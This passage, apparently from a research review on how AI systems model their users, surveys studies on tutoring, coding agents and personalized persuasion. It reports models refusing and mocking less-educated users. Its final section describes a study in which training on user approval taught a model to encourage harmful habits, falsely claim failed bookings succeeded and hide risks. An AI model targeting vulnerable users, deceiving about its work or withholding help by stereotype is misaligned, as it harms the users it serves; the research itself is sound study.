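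The researchers repeated part of the test on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with unknown users. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. Several recent models that rarely mentioned the user still behaved differently depending on who the user was. The people with the largest effect also varied by model. In a full run on GLM-5.2, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect, and Askell ranked 45th of the 280 people.

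Large, recent models therefore do act on information about their users without mentioning it. But Zhong and colleagues told the models who the user was, so the models only had to connect that with information they already had. The experiment doesn't show that models infer unstated facts from a conversation and then act on them without saying so. It also measured only the models' behavior, not their internal activity. The studies that read and edited internal activity all used open models, most with 7 to 13 billion weights and the largest with 70 billion. Outsiders can't repeat those studies on the leading commercial models because the companies keep the weights private.

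Another gap is that the researchers mostly looked for traits that are easy to label, such as age, gender and income, but helping someone depends more on what they know, believe and want. Holmov and colleagues come closest by looking at intent and at how complex a user's reasoning seems, but they don't test whether a model tracks what someone knows about a particular subject.

A test based on the beginner with the slow program could fill this gap. Researchers could collect pairs of conversations with nearly the same vocabulary, in which one user's earlier mistake shows that she doesn't understand list lookups and the other user has shown that he does. They would first confirm that a wording classifier can't tell the two conversations apart. If a probe could tell them apart, and if editing what it read turned a lesson into a one-line answer without changing the rest of the reply, word association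 would no longer be a plausible explanation. The companies that build the largest models could run this test on them now.

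## How much does a user model improve help?

Editing a model's estimate of the user can change a reply without making it better. To test whether a user model helps, researchers could have the same assistant explain the same task to three groups of learners like the beginner with the slow program. The assistant would have a true profile of each learner in the first group, no profiles for the second, and another learner's profile for each person in the third. A week later, everyone would try to speed up a different program without AI, and the researchers would count how many in each group succeed.

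Comparing true profiles with no profile shows how much the information improves the assistant's answers. The swapped profiles show how much worse the answers get when the profile is wrong. They also test whether accuracy matters at all, since any profile might prompt the assistant to write longer or more careful answers.

Suppose that 50 of every 100 learners succeed with no profile, 60 with a true one and 35 with a swapped one. A right guess then gains 10 learners and a wrong one loses 15, so the assistant should use its user model only if it is right more than 60% of the time. The guesses in the dashboard that Chen and colleagues built were right 78% of the time after six turns. At that rate the gain is

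0.78 × 10 − 0.22 × 15 = 4.5

which is less than half of what a perfect user model would achieve. (The numbers of learners are invented, and the dashboard guessed age, gender and education, not what anyone knew about Python.)

### Tutoring trials

A trial in Taipei comes close to part of this design (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). The researchers ran a five-month Python course in ten high schools and analyzed results from 770 students. All had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which held back answers until a student had made a real effort. The researchers randomly assigned each student either to a fixed series of exercises, from easy to hard within each module, or to exercises that a program chose using an estimate of what that student knew.

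The estimate was an explicit user model, richer than the one Bayesian knowledge tracing uses. Students rarely wrote correct code on the first try, often because of a syntax error, so a method that records only right and wrong answers would have shown no learning. The program instead estimated where a student started in each module, how good they could become and how fast they improved. It tracked many combinations of these three numbers and gave more weight to the ones that fit what the student did. Some of the evidence came from a language model, which assessed how many serious attempts the student had made and how useful their conversations with the chatbot were. The program then simulated many possible series of exercises, picked the one with the best predicted result and assigned its first exercise.

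At the end, the students took a written exam without devices. Those with chosen exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some Python skill gained almost nothing (0.008). Both groups completed about the same number of exercises, but students with chosen exercises spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to this extra engagement, but warn that their analysis doesn't prove it because engagement wasn't randomly assigned.

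The trial tests only the use of a user model to choose exercises. It doesn't measure the effect of pitching explanations at a student's level, because both groups had the same chatbot. The chosen exercises were also harder on average, so some of the gain might come from the different mix of exercises rather than from matching them to each student. A small pilot suggests otherwise, since harder exercises mainly helped experienced students, and the students who gained in the main trial were beginners. A third group could have settled this by doing exercises chosen for a classmate, which would have kept the mix the same without matching the exercises to the student.

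Other trials compare an AI tutor with students' usual revision or with human tutors. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students preparing for GCSE science, the exams taken at about 16 in England, scored 0.33 standard deviations higher with an AI tutor than with their usual revision. That is twice the effect in Taipei, but it includes the effect of everything the tutor did, including setting questions, and of simply having a tutor available. Nearly a third of the students also dropped out before the final test, more of them from the comparison group. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 students in five British schools. Students who got messages drafted by LearnLM did at least as well as students who chatted with human tutors. Expert tutors checked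 every draft and revised it when needed, so the result doesn't show how well the model alone judged what a student knew.

*DeepTutor* (2026) describes a test that removed the learner's profile from a tutoring system and left the rest in place. Scores fell most for personalization and for how well the material fit the learner. This is the right comparison, but those scores don't show whether the profile improves teaching. A tutor that knows nothing about the student will obviously score lower on personalization, but it could still teach just as well.

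### Telling the model what the user wants

Researchers have tested what happens when a model gets correct information about a user's goal, as opposed to their knowledge. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) took problems with checkable answers and built a conversation backwards from each, so that the last request was the original problem. Along the way, a scripted user adds details, changes them or moves on to a related task. For example, the user might ask for a restaurant in New York, mention that they are vegan, change the area to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table.

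After six such changes, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 80.5% of a set of school math problems, compared with 99.0% when it got each problem all at once. Changes of task lowered the score most. It was 87.5% after two changes of task alone, 96.0% after two added details, and 97.0% after two revised details. The older GPT-5.1 also had trouble stating what the user currently wanted. It was right at least 96% of the time after added or revised details, but 89% after one change of task and 82% after two.

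The researchers then restated the user's exact current goal at every turn. On database queries with changes of task, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, against 80% for the same queries asked outright. Knowing the goal perfectly therefore recovered about two thirds of the loss, though the test had only 100 questions. The rest must have another cause, perhaps leftover material from earlier in the conversation. The comparison isolates how much knowing the user's goal improves results, but it is an easy case of user modeling, because the user states every part of the goal at some point and the model only has to keep track.

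A correct user model is also of little use to a system that can't work out what follows from it. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real counseling and persuasion dialogues. Most of the models inferred a speaker's beliefs, feelings and intentions with at least 80% accuracy. But when given only a list of those mental states and asked which of four continuations fit it, most did about as well as random guessing. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, at about 83%, and weaker models did much better when given its written reasoning. The task is artificial, since an assistant normally has the conversation too, and scores rose as the researchers put the conversation back.

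Supporters of user modeling may point to Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Words*, who edited correct labels for a speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions into the internal activity of two small Llama 3 models. The dialogues were negotiations over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. The edited models' replies beat those of the unedited models in 63% of comparisons for one size of model and 67% for the other. (The abstract and the discussion disagree about which was which.)

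These win rates are weak evidence of how much a user model improves help. Three other language models, o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged which reply was closer to what the human negotiator had written. Nobody measured whether either negotiator got a better deal. In the tests on intentions, the label described the same human reply that the judges used for comparison, so the edited model had a hint about the answer. An assistant would also have to infer the labels itself. When Jafari and colleagues tried to read both negotiators' priorities from the larger model's activity, they got both right in 46 of 100 dialogues.

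Luo and colleagues tested their system with and without its running estimate of a user's hidden state. The system counseled simulated clients who weren't ready to change a habit. With the estimate, 75.9% of them reached a stage called "preparation", compared with 62.1% without it. The percentages fit a group of 29 clients, which would mean 22 reached the stage with the estimate and 18 without it. Removing either of two other parts of the system also gave 62.1%, so the estimate mattered no more than those parts did. This measure shows whether the system moved clients toward a goal its designers had chosen, which is closer to persuasion than to explanation.

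### Coding agents that model their developer

The most dramatic results come from software development. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned 500 real programming problems into vague requests from simulated developers. Each developer followed one of 15 profiles based on recorded sessions with real people. Some preferred short exchanges, answered only one question and became annoyed if the agent asked more. The agent could use records of 20 earlier sessions with the same developer, and automatic tests checked whether it had solved the problem.

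With Claude Sonnet 4, a standard coding agent solved 18.1% of the problems. It solved 59.7% when it could consult a second agent that had condensed the earlier sessions into a profile of the developer. (The paper's introduction gives 13.5% and 57.4%.) Raw records helped much less than a profile. On all three models tested, an agent that searched the records itself did worse than one that could consult the second agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved only 14.4%, while an agent without any records solved 18.7%.

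Knowing a developer's habits probably helped the agent pass tests unrelated to those habits because the simulated developer had the full description of the problem. An agent that knew how this developer liked to be approached could get more of that description from them.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the user model, because the adviser also saw the current session and could have improved the work by giving a second opinion. On another set of vague requests, with no earlier sessions to learn from, the adviser still raised the score from 51.9% to 63.4%. Giving it another developer's records would show how much of the larger gain depends on knowing this particular person. The adviser can be a very small model. With GPT-5 nano in that role, the agent solved 38% of a sample of 100 problems, for about two cents a session.

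The same experiment shows why ratings aren't enough. The simulated developers rated the agent with an adviser 3.62 out of 5 on average, and the standard agent 2.57. But they were also highly satisfied with failed work more often when the agent had an adviser (21.5% compared with 8.8%). Zhou, Chen and colleagues read 44 of these cases and concluded that the users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, not falling for false claims of success. Even so, a company that looked only at satisfaction would have overestimated how much of the work was done.

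Seventeen professional developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74% of the adviser's 174 suggestions as they stood and another 12% with changes. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers don't claim that anyone became more productive.

### When the user model is wrong

When an assistant underestimates a user's knowledge, the harm is hard to notice. If it wrongly infers that she can't follow technical detail, it leaves the detail out. She doesn't know what is missing, so she doesn't complain, and the assistant gets no sign that it was wrong. A tutoring program that underestimates a student still sets her another exercise, and her correct answer raises the estimate.

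In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, whose correct answers don't depend on who is asking. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker. The drop was largest when both were true. Claude refused to answer those users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

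The refusals show how stereotyping causes this harm. Claude withheld an answer from one user that it gave to other people, relying on a stereotype about villagers and saying that the question's terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, sometimes including imitations of broken English.

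This design isolates the effect of the profile, because the rest of the prompt stays the same, and it measures accuracy. But the models are now old, and few people introduce themselves the way the invented biographies do before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these biographies were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effect.

Newer studies have looked at how people write as well as what they say about themselves, with mixed results. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the two in the open models Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black. When the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English instead, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were closer to a reference text, though also more negative about sensitive subjects. So a model may react to a stated identity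 and a dialect in opposite ways. However, the study used only one short instruction for each dialect, and different wording might have had another effect.

But models can be less accurate when a question is worded in a different dialect or style. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that several mostly small models did worse on average when the same questions were asked in non-standard dialects of English. On one general-knowledge test, accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly in standard English fell by 7 to 20 percentage points when those questions were rewritten in Singaporean or African American English. Those figures overstate the effect somewhat, because any rewording will turn some lucky right answers into wrong ones. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), researchers rewrote test material in the styles of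 many imaginary people, always in correct English, and some styles still lowered every model's scores. This suggests that bad grammar isn't the whole explanation.

In the largest of these studies, *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested how the fluency of a request affects the answer. They translated Chinese users' real requests for help with writing into English of varying quality and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. The models' answers mirrored weak vocabulary and organization, but not spelling mistakes. When a request scored one point higher on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency, the answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, so going from worst to best on that aspect would add at most about 0.4 points. The answers were scored by a language model that agreed only moderately with human raters.

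None of these rewording studies proves that the models formed a lower estimate of the user. A poorly organized request is harder to understand, and the models may have matched its style. To separate these explanations, researchers could leave the request in perfect English and make only an earlier, unrelated message from the same user less fluent. If the answer still got worse, the model's estimate of the user would be the likely cause.

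### Inferring or asking

An assistant that is unsure about its user can also ask, if the answer is worth the interruption. All the agents in the coding experiment could ask questions and had instructions to do so when uncertain. The standard agent still solved only 18.1% of the problems when the simulated developers differed in their habits. It solved 51.9% on the other set of requests, where every simulated user followed the same instructions. The two sets differ in other ways too, but questions seem to recover much more of the missing information when the user is willing to answer them.

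The experiment by Tack and colleagues suggests roughly how much a well-chosen question could help. Restating the user's goal recovered two thirds of the loss after changes of task. An assistant could get the same information by asking "So now you want a table for two in Brooklyn, at a vegan place?" and getting a yes. The researchers restated the goal at every turn, and asking that often would annoy users. But the models kept track of added and revised details quite well, so an assistant could ask only when the user seems to have moved on to something else.

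Questions work less well for finding out what someone knows. If the assistant asks the beginner what she needs, she may say a faster laptop. The students in Taipei could tell their chatbot what they found difficult, yet beginners still learned more when a program chose their exercises. Chung and colleagues note that students often lack the skills to direct their own learning. An assistant can instead ask a question that reveals a misunderstanding, such as asking the beginner what she thinks the program does with each name. It still has to infer what she knows from her answer.

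Asking is clearly better than guessing based on a group the user seems to belong to. A user from a small village, for example, can say in a few words whether she wants the technical answer. If the assistant remembers her reply, it doesn't have to ask again, and its user model contains what she said about herself instead of a stereotype.

### Assistants and autonomous agents

In the coding experiment, the agent went from solving fewer than a fifth of the problems to solving more than half, even though automatic tests decided the score, which should have left little for a user model to add. That counts against the hope that progress in user modeling will favor assistants over agents that work alone. The gain seems substantial, though it can't be ranked against the one in Taipei because the two use different measures.

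The hope is better founded when the instructions are complete. GPT-5.5 solved 86% of a sample of 50 programming problems when it got the full description, so a user model could have added at most 14 points. Changing requests lowered its score by 6 points on these problems, compared with 18.5 on school math, perhaps because existing code limits what a request can mean. But GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero on the same programming problems when the requests kept changing, because it used up its allowance of 100 actions per turn, mostly on searching through files.

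An agent therefore seems to gain more from a user model when its instructions leave more out. Tutors may be different. Researchers could test this by building a tutor and a coding agent on the same model, giving each one the user's real profile, another user's profile or no profile, and gradually making the instructions more complete. Once the instructions are complete, the agent should gain nothing more from knowing its user. The tutor should still gain, because even a clear question about slow code needs a different answer for someone who has never heard of a set.

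## Does knowing the person make an AI more persuasive?

Comparing true profiles, swapped profiles and no profile would also show how much a user model helps a persuader. Most research on AI persuasion instead measures how persuasive AI is, usually compared with people. AI can score high on this measure even if information about the individual adds nothing.

Comparing an AI that has personal data with human persuaders doesn't show how much the data help. Suppose a chatbot shifts opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale without profiles of the people it talks to and by 11 points with them, while human canvassers shift opinions by 5. The chatbot with profiles is more than twice as persuasive as the canvassers, but the profiles account for only 1 of its 11 points.

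### AI against human persuaders

For a while, AI and humans seemed about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. Language models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. This average is weak evidence about current systems, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and some of the models were as old as GPT-3. It is even weaker evidence about user modeling, because only one of the seven studies gave the AI any information about the individual.

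Newer models are clearly more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The AI shifted agreement with British policy proposals by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people recruited online did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

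The experiments varied who did the persuading, whether the debaters had coaching, and how much the AI could write. None of the main results compares an AI that had information about the person with one that didn't, so they can't show whether a user model makes an AI more persuasive.

The results do suggest another explanation for the AI's success. It wrote 294 words per reply and sent them in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practiced against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers could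 no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. The AI's success can therefore be explained without assuming that it understood people better than the debaters did.

### What a few facts about the person add

The best-known evidence that personalization makes an AI more persuasive comes from online debates. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts had 81.7% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's position than people who debated a human. If 40 in 100 people moved toward a human opponent's position, about 55 in 100 would move toward GPT-4's.

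*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 had 900 participants and a figure of 81.2%. It also gives GPT-4 a success rate of 64.4%. The two percentages express the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 (81.2% above even) correspond to a probability of 64.4%.

In one debate experiment, GPT-4 was about 80% more persuasive than human debaters when it had its opponent's demographics. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) cites this figure as the gain from personalization, as people often do, but it doesn't compare GPT-4 with and without the demographics. GPT-4 without them also did better than the humans, by a smaller margin that could be due to chance (p = 0.31). The demographics may well have helped, but a clear result with them and an unclear one without them don't prove that they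 made a difference. The human debaters seem to have gained nothing from the same facts, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024).

In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested this more directly by comparing political messages that GPT-4 wrote with and without microtargeting, which means fitting a message to an individual's personal data. According to Timm and colleagues' summary, the two kinds of message were equally persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that this was a single-shot test, so it left open whether personal data might help more in a conversation.

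A much larger study soon tested that. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They personalized the conversations in three ways:

- They put the person's starting opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, into the model's instructions, along with the person's written explanation of it.
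- They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations together with the participants' opinions, explanations and nine further facts, such as age and party.
- They trained a second model on the same information to predict which of several possible replies would move this particular person most, and sent that reply.

On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of simply telling it to be persuasive, which is about five times as much. The researchers also estimate that each additional checkable claim went with another 0.30 points. By that measure, everything the models learned in advance about a person was worth one or two more facts. (The facts didn't have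 to be right. The newest version of GPT-4o was most persuasive when told to use information, but only 62% of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.)

Personal data may also make a model less persuasive. Timm, Talele and Haimes had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, under several sets of instructions. With a plain prompt, the model moved people toward its side in 43% of debates. When it also had their demographics and personality test scores, it did so in 34%. With so few participants, the margin of error on each figure is about 17 points, so the drop may be due to chance. But the researchers noticed that the model with personal data devoted much of its text to expressing sympathy for its opponents and restating their opinions, which left less room for facts.

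This complicates the survey's argument that personalization only adds to a persuader's options, so researchers should ask which kind works best rather than whether any kind can work. A real model may use personal information even when it doesn't help, whereas an ideal persuader would ignore it.

### When the profile is wrong

Few persuasion experiments test how people respond to messages tailored to someone unlike them. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested this with short social media posts that asked Americans to donate to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 and human writers each wrote generic posts and posts tailored to 24 kinds of reader, defined by age group, gender, politics and religion. Each participant saw six posts and could divide ten cents among the charities or keep it. Some posts were written for the participant's own group and some for the opposite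 one, so an older, religious, right-wing man might see an appeal written for a young, left-wing woman with no religion.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, personalized posts raised an average of 13.7% of the ten cents, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. A correct profile therefore added about a quarter of a cent per person.

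These figures combine posts by humans and by GPT-4.5. The model's posts were the same in both experiments, but the human writers were different. Students and graduates with behavioral training wrote the human posts for the first experiment, and ordinary people wrote those for the second, addressing others like themselves. The gain may therefore come partly from writers knowing their own group, although it didn't differ significantly between human and AI posts.

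Participants also rated how persuasive each post was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's generic posts scored 4.94, its personalized posts 4.93 and its falsely personalized posts 4.55. On this measure, using a profile would not have helped however accurate it was, and a wrong profile lowered the score by 0.39 points. The donations are better evidence of what people will do, but both measures suggest that knowing a few demographic labels adds little to persuasiveness.

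A comparison that doesn't include a generic ad can make personality labels look more useful than they are. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone ads for people high in openness (roughly, curiosity and a taste for new ideas) and for people high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry). They tested these and human-written ads on 400 people. After seeing the AI's ad for open people, people high in openness rated the phone 4.14 out of 5, while others rated it 3.71. Matching the ad to neuroticism produced no gain, and people high in neuroticism seemed slightly less inclined to buy.

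But the openness result compares two kinds of people looking at the same ad, and people who like new things may rate a new phone higher whatever the ad says. The experiment didn't test this by showing both groups a generic ad. In a second experiment, with 800 people, AI-made ads beat human-made ones 59.1% to 40.9% without using any information about the viewer. The two results can't be compared directly because the second experiment's ads came from newer models and included pictures.

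### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A persuader can respond to how someone reacts during a conversation, as well as to fixed traits such as age and party. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested this with 24 people, who wore a virtual-reality headset while talking to a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against opinions they held, in replies of at most two sentences. In half the conversations, it received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message.

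Before participants knew about the measurements, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received them and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole session, the chatbot moved opinions 0.57 points more on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. People moved toward its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

These are large effects for so little information, and they might not have much to do with reading anyone's feelings. Along with the measurements, the chatbot received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. As a result, about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% in the other conversations. People may have found it more persuasive because it made statements where it would otherwise have asked questions. Wei and colleagues say the result doesn't show that the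 chatbot recognized emotions accurately.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heartbeat data. If it were just as persuasive, the instructions would explain the effect. In a preliminary test, independent judges nearly always saw the replies adapt to emotion when the model had both the measurements and the instructions, but seldom when it had only one of them. The judges assessed only whether the replies looked adapted, so the test didn't measure persuasion.

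After the researchers told participants about the measurements, ratings of the chatbot dropped, and the advantage of having the measurements shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance. The researchers always told them halfway through the session, so the drop might be due to the disclosure or to something else about the later conversations. Participants' opinions didn't clearly move more or less than before.

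### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Salvi and colleagues' headline figure comes from comparing a personalized AI with humans, the advertising study compares one kind of viewer with another, and only some of the experiments compare an AI that has personal data with the same AI without it.

Chance is another reason. If people's final opinions vary by about 20 points around what their starting opinions would predict, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, and about 34,000 to have the same chance of detecting a 0.43-point difference. Most of these experiments had a few hundred participants or fewer. If the true effect is that small, many such experiments will miss it, and the ones that find an effect will overestimate its size.

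*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that it also matters whether a study gives the model people's stated preferences or their demographics. Demographics are a poor guide to why someone holds an opinion. Suppose a 60-year-old conservative opposes a new bicycle lane on her street because her husband uses a wheelchair and she is afraid of losing the parking space outside their house. A model that has only her age and politics might infer that she objects to the cost. A neighbor who wanted her support would ask why she was against the lane, and then tell her that the plan keeps the disabled parking.

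Some invented numbers show how labels could be nearly useless while reasons are valuable. Suppose an argument that answers someone's real objection moves her by 20 points and any other argument moves her by 5. An AI that knows nothing about her picks the right objection 20% of the time. One that has her labels picks it 30% of the time. The average shifts are:

No information: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8

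Labels: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5

Her actual reason: 20

The labels add 1.5 points and the reason adds 12.

The large 2025 study is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because it measured the value of having information in advance, beyond whatever user model the AI formed during the conversation. One of its methods gave the model the person's own explanation of their opinion, and the gain was still below 1 point. But the models without that explanation also had a conversation with the person, which lasted seven turns on average. Someone who opposes a bicycle lane will usually say why in the first reply or two, and from then on both models have her reason.

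The same study found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Answering people's objections may explain this, but a chatbot that replies several times can also present far more evidence than fits in 200 words, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Other results give less support to the idea that persuaders should listen. The models were less persuasive when told to use deep canvassing than when simply told to persuade. Deep canvassers ask people about their experiences and listen without judging. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders who said they relied mostly on stories, on the other person's values or on open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. Neither finding settles the matter, because listening takes up turns in a short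 conversation, and people can ask good questions without having a good answer to what they hear.

### Answering someone's own reasons

*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2024) describes an experiment closer to what the neighbor did. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they saw for it. GPT-4 then used what they had written to argue against the theory. Caffier and colleagues report that belief fell by roughly 20% among 2,190 believers, and that the effect lasted two months.

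Someone might believe the moon landings were fake because the flag appears to wave where there is no wind. A general rebuttal is that the astronauts brought back rocks. A rebuttal that addresses this person's reason is that a rod held up the top edge of the flag, and cloth swings for longer without air to slow it. A believer who has heard about the rocks many times may never have heard an explanation for the flag.

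The experiment compared these conversations with conversations about unrelated subjects, so it measured the effect of discussing the conspiracy theory with an AI that argued against it. It didn't isolate the effect of addressing each person's own reasons, because nobody received an equally long and well-informed rebuttal that ignored those reasons. Some of the 20% probably came from evidence that would have worked on most believers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

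Giving more evidence might substitute for a user model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, as one of several explanations for why making many claims is persuasive, that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a given person is most receptive to. Suppose there are 50 arguments for the bicycle lane and only the one about parking would persuade the woman who opposes it. An AI that picks 12 arguments at random has a 24% chance of including that one, and an AI that picks 37 has a 74% chance. A perfect user model would raise both chances to 100%, which is a gain of 76 percentage points for the AI with 12 arguments but only 26 for the one with 37.

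If this is right, experiments with long, fact-filled replies are the least likely to find that a user model helps. The heartbeat experiment used two-sentence replies and found a much larger effect, but it differs from the others in so many ways that this is only weak evidence. Knowing the person might also matter more where people won't take in 300 words at a time, as in text messages or spoken conversation.

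### Separating the user model from fluency and volume

The cleanest test would show the same text to two people. Each participant would state an opinion and their main reason for it, and an AI would write a reply of fixed length with a fixed number of claims. The reply would be read by the person it was written for and by someone of the same age, gender and party who holds the same opinion just as strongly, but for a different reason. For example, the woman worried about parking would read the reply to her objection, and so would someone who opposes the lane because of its cost.

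Both people read the same reply, so its fluency, accuracy and amount of evidence are the same for each. If it persuades the intended reader more on average, the difference must come from how well it fits that person's reasons. Matching the readers on age, gender and party ensures that the fit isn't just to a demographic group.

The experiment would also need replies written with no information about the reader and replies written from demographic labels alone. A reply that answers the wrong objection might be worse than a good general one, as the falsely personalized donation appeals were in one of the two experiments. If so, the gap between the two readers would partly reflect the harm done by a bad fit, and researchers would need the general replies to measure how much a good fit adds. They could repeat the experiment with 5 claims and with 25 to find out whether more evidence makes the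 user model less useful.

This is harder to test in conversations, because even without a profile, an AI will learn the person's reasons as they talk. With an open model, researchers could let the conversation run normally and edit the model's estimate of what the person cares about, as others have edited a model's estimate of a user's income. They would have to check that the edited model still made as many claims and wrote as well as before. If the wrong estimate made it less persuasive, its model of the user must have been helping it persuade.

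Under the same assumption about how much opinions vary, the written version could reliably detect a 5-point difference between intended and unintended readers with about 250 people in each group. If several thousand people in each group produced no detectable difference, knowing someone's reasons would add less than a point to a written appeal's effect, about as little as the labels do.

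## How a user model can be turned against the user

Knowing a few facts about people makes an AI only slightly more persuasive on average, but an assistant can harm someone without being unusually persuasive. It may only need to tell which users will like a harmful answer. If a company trains its assistant on users' approval, and some users approve of answers that hurt them, the training rewards the assistant for finding those users, even if nobody instructs it to.

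Some invented numbers show how. Suppose people with a gambling problem ask an assistant whether to keep playing, and rate its answer from 1 to 10. Most of them, 98%, give honest advice an 8 and encouragement a 2. The other 2% want permission, so they give honest advice a 3 and encouragement a 9. The assistant's average rating depends on whom it encourages:

Nobody: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90

Everybody: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14

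Only the 2%: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02

An assistant gets the best ratings by being honest with everyone if it can't tell these users apart, but by encouraging the 2% to gamble if it can. The shop's chatbot that hid the existing warranty cover was built to sell, whereas the company behind this assistant may want only satisfied users.

### Training a model on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this happens in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. It talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained Llama to write more replies like those in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and fewer like those in the bottom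 sixteenth. They repeated this for several rounds, much as a company might retrain its assistant on each new batch of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

They built four settings, and at first all the simulated users rewarded bad behavior:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit. The model learned to give it. It told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that selling medicine from her pharmacy would be like taking out a temporary loan.
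- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
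- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's opinion, however extreme it was.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion weights.

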